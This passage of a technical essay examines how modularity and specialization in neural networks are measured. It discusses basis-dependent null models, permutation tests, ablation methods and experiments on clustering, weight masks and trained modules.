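Rotation can make the test useless. In the linear network that carries two signals, a 45-degree rotation gives all the weights the same absolute value. Shuffling absolute values then changes nothing, so the network gets the same score as all its shuffled copies.

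Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the nonzero weights of pruned networks, which keeps the pattern of connections. The trained networks were also more clusterable than these copies, but the copies were more clusterable than the ordinary shuffled ones, especially in networks trained with dropout. So the low n-cuts come partly from which connections remain after pruning and partly from how large their weights are. Rescaling preserves this distinction, but rotation generally destroys it by making the zero weights nonzero.

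### The reference inside Q

The modularity score Q has a null model built into its formula. If kᵢ is the sum of row i of the similarity matrix and K is the sum of all its entries, the expected similarity of units i and j is

kᵢkⱼ/K

This is still the default in brain research, according to *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020).

Rescaling units does not change the expected similarities in proportion to the actual ones. In the earlier example with two pairs of units, the covariance was 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. Every row sum is 1.1 and the total is 4.4, so the expected similarity is 0.275 for any two units. Rescaling one unit of each pair by 100 raises the covariance between those two units from 0.1 to 1,000, but raises their expected similarity only from 0.275 to about 504. Two units that were less similar than expected therefore become more similar than expected.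 Normalized similarities avoid this problem.

Rotation changes the row sums even of a normalized matrix. Covariance matrices that keep their signs and diagonal are a partial exception, because the null model rotates with them if the rotation leaves the all-ones vector fixed, as LayerNorm requires. Lange and colleagues take absolute values and set the diagonal to zero, so the exception doesn't cover their scores.

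There is also reason to doubt this reference in any basis. For correlations, *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) shows that a unit's row sum is its covariance with the sum of all the standardized units. The expected correlation of two units is then the product of their correlations with that sum. For independent units the expected correlation should be zero, but this formula generally gives a different value. It also penalizes large groups, which contribute most to the sum. In one example, 1,000 variables form eight groups, with perfect correlation within groups and none between them. The largest group has 502 members, and the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.75 inside it, so the actual correlation of 1 exceeds the expected value by only about 0.25.

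The same paper proposes other null models. The simplest is the identity matrix, which represents no correlation between different units. Another removes the eigenvalues that random noise would produce and, if necessary, the largest eigenvalue, which often reflects a tendency of all units to rise and fall together. When the basis is rotated, a null model based on eigenvalues rotates with the correlations or covariances it is computed from. Q still depends on the basis, because it adds up matrix entries over groups of units, and the rotation changes those entries.

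The choice of null model can determine whether modularity is significant. In *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018), none of five empirical correlation matrices had significant modularity under one eigenvalue-based null model. Under a different null model, even a reference matrix designed to preserve only each node's total correlation had significant groups.

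### Permuting each unit's activations

A third kind of null model randomizes the data instead of the graph. It takes a table X of activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each unit, and randomly permutes each column separately. Each unit keeps its distribution of activations, but any relationship between units is due to chance. *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (Armanetti, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar column-by-column resampling to test whether people's questionnaire answers divide them into groups.

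The permutation method comes from parallel analysis, a way of choosing how many principal components to keep. According to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), Horn introduced it in 1965 with simulated independent data, and Buja and Eyuboglu replaced the simulations with permutations in 1992. Starting with the largest, the analyst compares each eigenvalue of the real covariance matrix with the eigenvalues of the same rank from the permuted copies, and keeps components until an eigenvalue fails to exceed a threshold, often the 95th percentile of the permuted values.

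Karasan shows why this reference depends on the basis. Suppose every column of X has mean zero, and let S = XᵀX/n be the covariance matrix. Permuting a column doesn't change its sum of squares, so the diagonal of S stays the same. Two columns permuted independently have an average covariance of zero. The average covariance matrix of the permuted data is therefore

diag(S)

which is S with everything off the diagonal set to zero. A rotation R turns X into XR and S into RᵀSR, which has the same eigenvalues as S. But the average reference becomes diag(RᵀSR), and its entries can be quite different.

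Take two uncorrelated units with variances 9 and 1, so that S = diag(9, 1). The average reference is also diag(9, 1), with a leading value of 9, the same as the leading eigenvalue of S. The data look unremarkable. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance matrix is

[[5, 4], [4, 5]]

Its eigenvalues are still 9 and 1, but the average reference is diag(5, 5), whose leading eigenvalue is 5. The leading eigenvalue of 9 now looks like evidence of structure.

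Parallel analysis uses a percentile instead of the average, but with enough data this makes little difference. With 192 inputs, the threshold after rotation would be about 5.7, so the method would keep one component. Before rotation, every permuted copy still has a unit with a variance of 9, so the threshold can't be below 9 and the method would keep no components.

Standardizing each unit to a variance of 1 doesn't solve the problem. The average reference is then the identity matrix in both coordinate systems, but the data's eigenvalues change from 1 and 1 before the rotation to 1.8 and 0.2 after it. The known conditions under which parallel analysis works also depend on the basis. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) argues that it works when each underlying factor affects more than a few variables. In the example, the factor with variance 9 affects one unit before the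 rotation and two after it.

### How much the reference matters in language models

Karasan tested this on five language models with about 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters: three Qwen models, SmolLM2 and Pythia. The task was to tell whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. The questions came from three collections covering company filings, scientific papers and general knowledge.

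For each passage, parallel analysis set the number of principal components of the model's activations to use. A score then measured how much of the answer's activations lay in the space of those components, and a fixed threshold turned the score into a decision. Karasan rotated the residual stream of each model in five ways and adjusted the weights to compensate. Five models, three collections and five rotations give 75 comparisons, each with 100 passages. In checks on ten prompts per model, the rotated models produced the same words as the originals.

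| Outcome after rotation | Result |
|---|---|
| Passages with a different number of components | 79 per cent in the median comparison |
| Passages with a different decision | 26 per cent in the median comparison |
| Question pairs where the passage without evidence and the one with it swapped order | 10 per cent in the median comparison |
| Size of the change in the number of components | median 2, range 0 to 12 |

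The median number of components was originally 39, so a typical change was small, but it still affected about a quarter of the decisions. Chance differences between permutations can't explain this. When Karasan repeated the analysis with new random permutations but no rotation, only 74 of 1,200 component counts changed, and none of the decisions did.

The score in these tests standardized each coordinate, which can change the real eigenvalues as well as the reference. To isolate the effect on the reference, Karasan ran another test that only subtracted the means. The real eigenvalues then stayed the same up to numerical error, but 1,141 of 1,200 component counts changed.

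Karasan also tried two scores that rotation can't affect, and on this task both distinguished the passages about as well as the score based on parallel analysis. In the median case, the probability of ranking a random passage with evidence above one without it was 0.697 and 0.712 for these two scores, compared with 0.703 for parallel analysis.

### Three properties that no reference can combine

A different randomization can't fully solve the problem. Karasan proves that a reference built only from the observed activations can't do all of the following:

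- keep the exact distribution of every coordinate
- rotate along with the data, so that rotating the activations simply rotates the reference
- remove the covariance between coordinates

The proof uses a rotation that makes an arbitrary direction the first coordinate. In the rotated coordinates, the reference must keep the data's distribution along that direction. Because the reference rotates with the data, it must also keep that distribution in the original coordinates. This holds for every direction, and the distributions along all directions together determine the full distribution. The reference therefore contains the same rows as the original data, perhaps in a different order, and has the same covariance.

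The theorem requires that all rotations be allowed, as in a residual stream with RMSNorm. For LayerNorm, Karasan instead gives an example in which an allowed rotation changes the number of components from 0 to 1.

The diag(9, 1) example shows the effect of giving up each property. The method in the last row applies a random rotation, permutes the columns and rotates back. Its value, 5 + 8/π, is the average over all angles.

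| Reference | Leading value before rotation | After rotation | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate permutation of each column | 9 | 5 | rotates with the data |
| Same permutation for all columns | 9 | 9 | removes covariance |
| Gaussian noise with the same total variance | 5 | 5 | keeps each distribution |
| Separate permutations, averaged over rotations | 7.5 | 7.5 | keeps each distribution |

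### From component counts to modules

Karasan studies component counts, not modularity, so the percentages above don't measure how often a partition, or the significance of a Q score, would change in the same models. The average reference and the theorem still apply to modularity, because they concern the randomized data, whatever one computes from them.

For instance, suppose a linear layer has four units, consisting of two independent copies of the diag(9, 1) pair. No two units are correlated, so the highest Q in a sample reflects only noise, as it does in the permuted copies. Rotating each pair by 45 degrees and adjusting the next weights to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged, but the correlation becomes 0.8 within pairs and stays 0 between them. Grouping the units by pair then gives a Q of 0.5. The permuted copies still contain only noise, so this grouping looks highly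 significant. The test result changes mainly because Q does, and the permutation test doesn't correct for that. With an invariant score, as in parallel analysis, a change in the null distribution alone can change the result.

Column permutation is easier to defend in a ReLU layer. The weights allow only reordering and positive rescaling, and rescaling a column before permuting it has the same effect as rescaling it afterwards. With normalized similarities, the test therefore gives the same result for every allowed version of the layer. Column permutation is also easier to defend for a questionnaire, because each column is a question that people answered, and nobody has a reason to rotate the questions. Neither argument applies to the residual stream of a transformer.

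One could also permute the coordinates of the interaction basis, which don't depend on the original units. But if the activations have mean zero, those coordinates are already uncorrelated, so the permutation could only test for statistical dependence other than correlation.

### References that do not depend on the basis

Gaussian noise and rotation-averaged permutations give the same reference in every rotated version of a layer, but they test a weaker hypothesis. In the diag(9, 1) example, both references have a leading value below 9, so the data count as structured under either one because the variances are unequal, even though the two signals are independent. In a wide layer, a random rotation usually spreads the variance over many coordinates, so a few dominant directions are enough to exceed the reference. Gaussian noise also doesn't preserve the shape of the activations' distribution,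 which may be mostly zeros with a few large values. Averaging over rotations takes more computation because every rotation needs its own permutations.

Another option is to compare against randomly initialized networks, as both Filan and colleagues and Lange and colleagues did. These networks' scores don't depend on the trained network, so changing its basis can't affect them. But training and pruning change many things besides modularity. On average, Filan and colleagues' pruned convolutional networks for MNIST had lower n-cuts than untrained networks, which ranged from 10.90 to 10.95, but higher n-cuts than their own shuffled copies. The two comparisons therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

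Pruning alone can produce such a gap. Fully connected networks trained on random images they couldn't learn had an average n-cut of 10.29 before pruning, about the same as untrained networks, and 9.34 after pruning. Untrained reference networks should therefore go through the same pruning as the trained ones.

A closer comparison is with networks trained and pruned in the same way on a task without separate parts. By this standard, the pruned MNIST networks don't stand out, because networks that had memorized random labels were at least as clusterable. This comparison requires choosing a control task and training many extra networks, which is rarely practical for large language models. Even with this reference, if rotating the trained network changes its score, its rank among the retrained networks can also change.

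## Which measures detect real specialization

A grouping can score better than its null model even if all its groups do the same job. Showing specialization requires evidence that was not used to form the groups. The most direct evidence is that ablating a group impairs some functions more than others. Units in a specialized group should also respond to the same kind of input feature. Researchers can also build modules into a network, then check whether a measure detects them and whether the modules learn to do separate jobs.

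### What removing a unit does

An ablation test is little help if its result depends on the coordinates, but rescaling a ReLU unit does not change the result. Removing a unit usually means setting its activation to zero, which takes away exactly its contribution to the next layer, whatever the scale. Fixing the unit at its average activation also gives the same result at every scale, because the average changes by the same factor as the activation.

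Setting a unit to zero and fixing it at its average can give different results. If a unit has the value 3 on every input, it carries no information about the input, and fixing it at its average changes nothing. Setting it to zero, however, changes the sums in the next layer and may make the network perform worse.

Rotation does change the damage. In the linear network that carries two signals, each unit at first carries one signal, so zeroing h₁ destroys y₁ and leaves y₂ intact. After the 45-degree rotation, zeroing h₁ gives

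y₁ = y₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/2

Both outputs are now wrong. The two versions compute the same function, but ablating units suggests specialization in only one of them.

Removing a direction instead of a unit avoids this, but one must also specify which directions to keep. In network B from the discussion of invariance, h = x₁(1, 0) + x₂(1, 1), with outputs y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = h₂. Removing the direction (1, 1) while keeping (1, 0) gives outputs of x₁ and 0. Orthogonal projection, the usual method, instead keeps the direction perpendicular to the removed one, here (1, −1). The outputs are then x₁ and −x₁/2, so the projection introduces a false signal in y₂.

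In general, let the columns of V be the directions to remove, and choose U so that Uᵀh is zero exactly for the vectors to keep. Removal then multiplies the activations by

P = I − V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ

If the activations change from h to Ah, V becomes AV and U becomes A⁻ᵀU. The product UᵀV stays the same and P becomes APA⁻¹, so the rest of the network computes the same damaged output. Orthogonal projection sets U = V, and the transformed projection generally remains orthogonal only if A is a rotation, perhaps with an overall change of scale.

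The right kind of ablation therefore depends on the layer. Zeroing units suits a ReLU layer, where units can be rescaled but not rotated without changing the network's function. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the changes that preserve the function are rotations, so orthogonal projection is suitable. The interaction basis supplies both V and U, because each coordinate has a direction to remove and the other coordinates determine what to keep.

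### Clusters compared with random groups

Hod and colleagues tested for specialization in image networks using partitions of two graphs. One graph is built from absolute weights, as in Filan and colleagues' work, and the other from squared rank correlations between the units' values before the ReLU. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so positive rescaling does not change it.

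They clustered each graph both across the whole network and layer by layer. There were 16 clusters in the smaller networks and 32 in those trained on ImageNet. If a cluster spanned several layers, they treated its part in each layer as a separate group. They then compared every group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

A group is important if removing it causes a large drop in test accuracy. Hod and colleagues measured coherence in three ways. The first is the range of the accuracy drops across classes, which is large when removal harms one class much more than another. The second is the group's total absolute activation before the ReLU on an image generated to maximize it. A high value suggests that the units respond to the same features. The third is the entropy of the class probabilities for that image, which is low if the image clearly belongs to one class.

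They summarized each comparison with two numbers. Let pᵢ be the percentile of group i among its random counterparts, where a low value means that few of them did as well. The Fisher statistic for n groups is

−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n

The first number has an expected value of 0.98 if the clusters are no better than random groups. The second number, the effect measure, is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a cluster's result and μ is the mean result of its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference.

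The two can disagree because the logarithm gives the best clusters extra influence. If half the clusters beat all 19 random groups and the other half lose to all of them, the Fisher statistic is about 1.86, even though the clusters are no better than random groups in the typical case.

The table covers the clusterings of whole networks. The first three networks are averages over five training runs.

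| Network | Graph | Importance, Fisher | Importance, effect | Image score, Fisher | Image score, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| | correlations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| | correlations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 (not significant) | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
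| | correlations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| | correlations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | weights | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| | correlations | – | – | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |
| | correlations | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – |

Of the 20 combinations of network and partition, including the layer-by-layer clusterings, 19 had a significant Fisher statistic for importance. But in 13 of the 20, the effect measure was below 1, so the typical cluster mattered less than a random group. In an extreme case, the weight partition of the CIFAR-10 network had significantly more highly important clusters than expected by chance, even though its effect measure was 0.68, the value that would result if every cluster did about half the damage of a random group.

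However, importance is only a rough sign of specialization. Suppose removing one group makes a ten-class network fail completely on one class without affecting the other nine. Overall accuracy falls by 10 points. If removing a random group lowers accuracy on every class by 15 points, that group counts as more important, even though its damage isn't selective.

The range of accuracy drops would detect this difference, but its Fisher statistic was significant in only 2 of 20 combinations, both weight partitions of the CIFAR-10 network, and every effect measure was below 1. The entropy test was significant in 4 of 20 combinations, and the image score in 15 of 20. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to be coherent with respect to input features but not classes. A network's clusters might well specialize by feature, since several classes can use the same edges or textures.

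The image score depends on the scale of the units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 multiplies its value before the ReLU by 100, which raises the score of any group that contains it. It can also change which image maximizes the total, and therefore the entropy. A high score could therefore come from large activations rather than from units responding to the same thing. Dividing each unit's value by its standard deviation before summing would remove this ambiguity.

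Redundancy could explain some of the results, since neurons that are near-copies of each other respond to the same images, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Hod and colleagues point out that correlation partitions should detect copies more easily than weight partitions, but did not reliably do better. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or weight decay, which should contain fewer copies. In these networks, the effect measure for importance rose from 0.68 to 1.03 for the whole-network weight partition and from 0.93 to 1.03 for the correlation partition. The Fisher statistic for the weight partition fell from 1.50 to 1.27 but remained above chance.

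In another experiment, Hod and colleagues used a task with a known division, adding two digits shown side by side, much as Filan and colleagues had. For fully connected networks, they visualized each first-layer cluster by its correlations with the pixels. Almost all clusters from both graphs responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups did so much less often. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the first layer, where incoming weights and correlations both reflect the pixels directly. It is harder to establish whether the groups remain separate deeper in the network.

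### Choosing the function first

One can also choose a function first and then look for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) do this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* because they think clustering units can miss the real division. In their view, the weights do the computing and the units are more like wires, so two functions may pass through the same unit but use different weights.

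Their method freezes a trained network and gives every weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. It then trains these probabilities on one part of the task, with a penalty that lowers each probability unless the weight is needed for that part. The final mask either keeps a weight unchanged or deletes it, because a continuous mask would let training rescale the weights and so perhaps create a new function.

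Rescaling a network's ReLU units doesn't change which mask is best, because deleting a weight has the same effect on the output at every scale and the penalty doesn't depend on the weight's size. Rotation would mix each weight with others, so a mask for the original weights would have no counterpart in the rotated network.

Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to add two pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. For each network, they then trained a mask for the first pair and inverted it to keep only the weights that the mask had deleted.

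| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on first pair | Accuracy on second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | mask for first pair | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | all other weights | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | mask for first pair | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | all other weights | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. The damage is highly selective in both directions, which is very clear evidence of specialization. But both sets of weights do addition, so the networks learned the same operation twice instead of using one module for both pairs.

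In another experiment, the networks had to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. With the mask for one operation applied, the feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the extra input specified the other, whereas the LSTM tended to produce invalid answers. Csordás and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

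They also looked for weights that serve a single class in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes, then further masks with one class left out of the data, so that these masks would remove weights needed only for that class. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, for example, the networks tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often have a blue background.

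Hod and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no specialization by class. Their networks were different, so the results do not contradict each other, but together they suggest that clustering units can miss specialization, because weights that serve one class need not form a cluster of units that serves that class.

Masks can also suggest specialization that isn't there. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites Wortsman and colleagues, who found masks for different tasks in a network with fixed random weights. Finding a mask that solves a task therefore doesn't prove that the trained network used those weights for it. Inverting the mask is a better test, because it shows whether the network can still do the task without those weights. But as Csordás and colleagues note, inversion works only if the two functions use entirely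 separate weights.

### Two modules with few connections between them

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tests whether two dense groups in a weight graph do different jobs when few connections run between them. Each network is built with two recurrent modules, which have 25 neurons each in the main experiment. Every neuron connects to all neurons in its own module, and each module sends a fraction p of the 625 possible connections to the other.

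Each of the two modules receives one handwritten digit. The network must report one of these digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity. In a modular solution, each module would recognize its own digit and send the other module only a single bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

The modularity score of this design follows directly from p:

Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

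It is 0 when p is 1 and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as p approaches 0.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They trained a separate network to recognize each digit from one module's activations, ablated a module to see which digit became harder to recognize, and checked which digit had more influence on the correlations between a module's states. For example, suppose the first method identifies a module's own digit with 100 per cent accuracy and the other digit with 55 per cent. Guessing gives 10 per cent, so they rescale these values to 1 and 0.5. The difference is 0.5, and if the other module is the mirror image, the network's specialization is also 0.5.

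The networks showed only weak specialization even when the modularity score, Q, was above 0.4, and all three measures rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. By the formula, a Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 connections in each direction, far more than are needed to carry one bit. Ten connections give a Q of 0.484, and a single connection gives 0.498. Q therefore changes very little over the range where specialization changes most.

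Béna and Goodman calculate Q from the number of connections, not their sizes, and use the true partition, so neither weight scale nor a poor clustering algorithm explains this false positive. A structural score can be high for the correct groups and still be a poor guide to what those groups do.

Specialization also depended on the data and the size of the modules, neither of which changes Q for a given p. It was weak when the two digits were often the same, since recognizing one then reveals much about the other. When both modules saw both digits, they specialized mainly if they were small, near the size at which one module could no longer recognize both.

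The functional measures can also miss a division of labour. In networks where each module had its own output, one module often made the decision while the other supplied information. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is arguably a form of specialization, but their measures count it as less specialized because the deciding module must have information about both digits. They also found that specialization changes over time. In networks with many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so a test's result can depend on the step at which it is applied.

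### Training networks to separate

More recent work has trained larger networks to form modules. Golechha and colleagues measure the separation of a layer by the share of squared weight that stays within clusters:

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² for i and j in the same cluster) / (sum of all Wᵢⱼ²)

With k clusters of equal size, chance gives about 1/k. Like the n-cut, C can change when one rescales units.

They first clustered ordinary networks using two similarity tables. One contains the weights, and the other contains the average cosine similarity of each weight's gradients during training, on the idea that weights that change together belong to the same circuit. On CIFAR-10, the gradients gave slightly better clusters, but C with two clusters was still only about 0.6, against 0.5 for chance. For the language model Pythia-70m, C was 0.60 with two clusters and 0.24 with four, slightly below the chance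 level of 0.25.

They then trained networks to maximize both C and accuracy. They assigned units to equal clusters in advance, more or less arbitrarily, because starting from the gradient clusters made no lasting difference. After two epochs of fine-tuning, Pythia-70m reached a C of 0.98 with two clusters and 0.97 with four. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component completely separated, and its embeddings used much the same waves as an ordinary network's.

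One clear benefit of separation was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections that did not help the network recognize it. The remaining circuits had on average 61 per cent more parameters in ordinary networks than in separated ones. Connections between modules made up less than 0.4 per cent of all parameters, so their removal alone can't explain the difference.

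The evidence for specialization is much weaker. The first version of the paper reported that modules specialized in different image classes. A later version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". Training the language model Gemma for separation on several categories of chemistry questions did not make its modules specialize by category, and the model performed worse.

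The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. The separated model failed on 80 per cent of the samples when only one module of a layer was switched on, whichever module it was, and the ordinary model failed far less often. The paper also counts how many modules can each handle a given sample alone, but the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same chart. Neither result shows that different modules handle different kinds of text.

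Other researchers have therefore looked for ways to encourage specialization directly. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes groups of neurons compete for inputs during training, so that each input uses only a few groups. It reports that accuracy stays close to that of ordinary training and that the groups' activations correlate with input classes, although such correlation is weaker evidence of specialization than selective damage. It also states that enforcing clusterability harms accuracy and does not produce semantic specialization, which agrees with the results for Gemma.

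### False alarms and misses

A measure can report modules where there is no specialization (a false alarm) or fail to detect a real division (a miss). Hod and colleagues compared only two ways of grouping in the same networks, by weights and by correlations. Weight partitions had significantly many important groups in 9 of 10 cases and significant image scores in 7 of 10, compared with 10 and 8 for correlation partitions. The difference is too small to favour either method. These are counts of significant tests, not rates of false alarms or misses, because nobody knows the true modules of those networks.

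The measured false alarms for weight graphs are more serious. Filan and colleagues found that networks that had memorized random labels were about as clusterable as networks trained on digits. Results from Béna and Goodman and from Golechha and colleagues show that even deliberately separating parts of a network need not make them specialize. In a small language-model experiment on upstream similarity by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, only one feature in each group of similar features changed the answer.

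There is less evidence on the downstream measures. Lange and colleagues compared their partitions with each other, not with ablation results. In the closest test, gradients recovered most of the known arithmetic neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. That test concerned single neurons' contributions to known tasks, so it does not show how well output sensitivity groups neurons. The main measured failure of the interaction basis is that Bushnaq and colleagues could not reliably use it to recover the known frequencies in modular addition.

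We can also use the definitions to predict errors the measures would make on networks whose structure is known. The table gives these predictions, not experimental results, and assumes that similarities are normalized. In the first row, each circuit contains several units with similar roles.

| Network | Weight graph | Correlation | Input sensitivity | Output sensitivity | Interaction basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
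| Two separate circuits with strongly correlated inputs | correct | miss | correct | correct | possible miss |
| Two separate circuits, each computing the absolute value of its own input | correct | correct | miss | correct | correct if the outputs have different variances |
| Two nearly separate ReLU circuits after unfavourable rescaling | miss | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| One undivided wide layer in which every unit has an exact copy | no false alarm from copying alone in a small example | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm | no false alarm from copying |

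The second row shows that input sensitivity can fail even with independent inputs. The two units of a circuit have an input sensitivity of zero, as in the earlier example of |x|. Every other pair also has a sensitivity of zero, so the measure cannot group the units. Correlation and output sensitivity both group them correctly, with a Q of 0.5. The entry for the interaction basis assumes that one has subtracted the means, and its condition on the variances rules out equal eigenvalues.

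Agreement between two measures is more informative when they are predicted to fail for different reasons. Correlation, input sensitivity and output sensitivity all count copies as modules, so agreement among them does not rule out that error. A weight graph with units at a standard scale could provide a more independent check, though it would still count weights that carry no useful signal.

A fair comparison would apply all five measures to the same trained networks, with modules that are specialized by construction. Gradient routing, a training method that Golechha and colleagues describe, could produce these modules because the researcher decides in advance which part of the network learns which task. The researcher could first use ablation to confirm that each part is needed for its own task and not for the others. They would then rescale and rotate the networks wherever the architecture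 allows, run every measure on each version, and count how often each measure finds the known modules.
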